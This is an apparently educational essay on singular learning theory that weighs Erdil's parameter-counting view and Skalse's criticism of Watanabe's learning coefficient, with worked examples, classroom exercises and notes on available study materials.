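If training samples parameter settings with probability proportional to exp(−βL), where L is the loss and β a constant, the probability of ending at a function f is proportional to exp(−c(f) − βL(f)). For example, at equal loss, a function with 4,096 settings is 64 times as likely as one with 64, and βL must be 4.2 lower for the second function to be equally likely. Erdil argues that functions with many settings are usually simple, so counting settings is enough to explain a preference for simple functions.

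One commenter objected that the count would depend on details of computer arithmetic, and that defining λ by volume needs only calculus anyway. Another gave the example of the model with output abx. All its optimal settings produce the zero function, so c(f) can't distinguish the origin from other points on the axes, but Watanabe's theory can. Erdil replied that the count should also include settings that produce nearly the same function, and that the origin then stands out. He accepted that a count at one fixed precision misses what happens as the precision increases, but didn't think that limit gave any new prediction about neural networks.

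Students can test this on a grid of 1,001 equally spaced values of μ between −1 and 1, with true mean 0. Exactly one value gives the true distribution in both the model with mean μ and the model with mean μ³, so the two models are equally complex by the exact count. Students can then count the values with K below 1/n.

| n | Mean μ | Mean μ³ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 141 | 521 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 241 |
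| 1,000,000 | 1 | 113 |

Counting with a tolerance recovers the difference between λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/6 until the grid becomes too coarse. So Erdil is right that the main idea doesn't require algebraic geometry, but a single count can't show how the count changes with n, which is what the learning coefficient describes. An advanced student could go on to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, which applies Watanabe's theorems to Solomonoff induction, the idealised form of prediction that Erdil compares with neural networks.

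The counting argument also assumes that training behaves like sampling, so it has the same problem with gradient descent. Erdil tried to derive the best learning rate for a language model from it and got roughly 2 × parameters × batch size / data. For 100 million parameters, batches of a million tokens and 10 billion tokens of data, this formula gives about 20,000, but engineers use rates far below 1. He concluded that the picture was probably missing something important.

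### Skalse's criticism

Skalse attended the 2023 summit and published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that November. He argues that the functions a model tends to learn depend on its prior and on its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each parameter. He concludes that Watanabe's theorems can't explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, because they hold for almost any prior and map.

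Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree 4 with 15 parameters. The constant term is θ₁, the coefficient of x is θ₂θ₃, that of x² is θ₄θ₅θ₆, and so on up to a product of five parameters for x⁴. The only data point is (1, 1), which both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, so the model will be biased towards the more complicated function. Murfet was unsure which coefficient was lower.

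If the inputs are spread out enough to determine the polynomial, λ = 5/2 for both the constant function and x⁴, because each of the five coefficients has its own parameters and contributes 1/2, whether its true value is 0 or 1. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. If the only data point is (1, 1), λ is 1/2 at every solution.

However, it is easy to build a model that does what Skalse wanted. Let f(x) = (1 + (w − 1)³)x⁴, with w uniform between −1 and 2. The zero function, at w = 0, has λ = 1/2, and x⁴, at w = 1, has λ = 1/6. The coefficient is within 0.01 of 1 on an interval of length 0.43, but within 0.01 of 0 on an interval of length 0.007. The prior therefore puts about 65 times as much probability on functions this close to x⁴ as on functions this close to zero. Watanabe's theorems apply to this model, so they can't guarantee a preference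 for functions that people find simple.

*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects that λ does depend on the parameter-function map, as well as on the prior and the true distribution. This is correct but answers only part of the criticism. The theorems show how λ affects the loss, but someone still has to explain why λ is low for neural networks on real data.

Murfet separated two questions that introductions often treat as one. The first is how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about finite data, gradient descent and relatively finite variance. The second is why neural networks generalise on the data people care about. He agrees that the theory has not explained this, and Skalse said this was exactly the point he was making. Murfet also admitted that some introductory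 posts had misled readers, and that people at the Berkeley meeting had believed the second question was settled. Carroll defended the title *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* as a way to attract attention to an unknown subject, and suspected that λ and simplicity usually go together in practice. Skalse thinks so too, but says this is an extra assumption.

Skalse's other main objection is that classical theory already explains generalisation with unlimited data, so results about that limit are likely to be weaker versions of more general ones. This goes too far, because a bound that treats the models with means μ and μ³ alike can't give the threefold difference in their losses. Skalse prefers the explanation that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to give simple functions, and that training resembles random sampling from the weights that fit the data. This explanation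 is close to Erdil's count and depends just as heavily on training resembling sampling.

A course could teach all this in an afternoon. Students would calculate a VC dimension, fill in the grid, and find λ for both of Skalse's functions before reading the replies. Foré suggests a table comparing what people want from a theory with what singular learning theory provides. Asking students to write this table would show whether they can distinguish Murfet's two questions.

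### Solutions, assessment and upkeep

Of these routes, Watanabe's graduate course most clearly includes formal assessment. The page for Windisch's 2026 lectures lists no exercises or exam. Fellows get comments from mentors, but a person studying alone may never learn that their proof is wrong, or that the exercise itself is wrong, as Furman's exercise on Hessians was.

Solutions have become easier to find. The materials that Iliad published in May 2026 include them, but devote only one day to the theory. The online notes *Singular Learning Theory* cover much more of Watanabe's books. In the companion post, *Singular Learning Theory Comprehensive − 1*, their author says they wrote the notes while learning the subject and asks for corrections, so readers should check the answers. *Illustrating Watanabe’s Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* follows the 2009 book chapter by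 chapter with one example, which partly makes up for the book's lack of exercises.

Students who calculate the learning coefficient λ by hand can check some of their answers by computer. Lin's page *Singular Learning* offers problem sets and a library for the algebra program Macaulay2 that computes λ from Newton polyhedra. This method sometimes gives only an upper bound.

Some of the materials are poorly maintained, a smaller problem that still wastes newcomers' time. The summit's playlist broke, and the reference version of Timaeus's guide still describes its opening reading on alignment as a Google document that will soon appear on LessWrong. Windisch's page is a better starting point for recordings. It links to the metauni sessions from 2022 and 2023 and to a research seminar listed as current, which is worth trying before the older metauni schedule.
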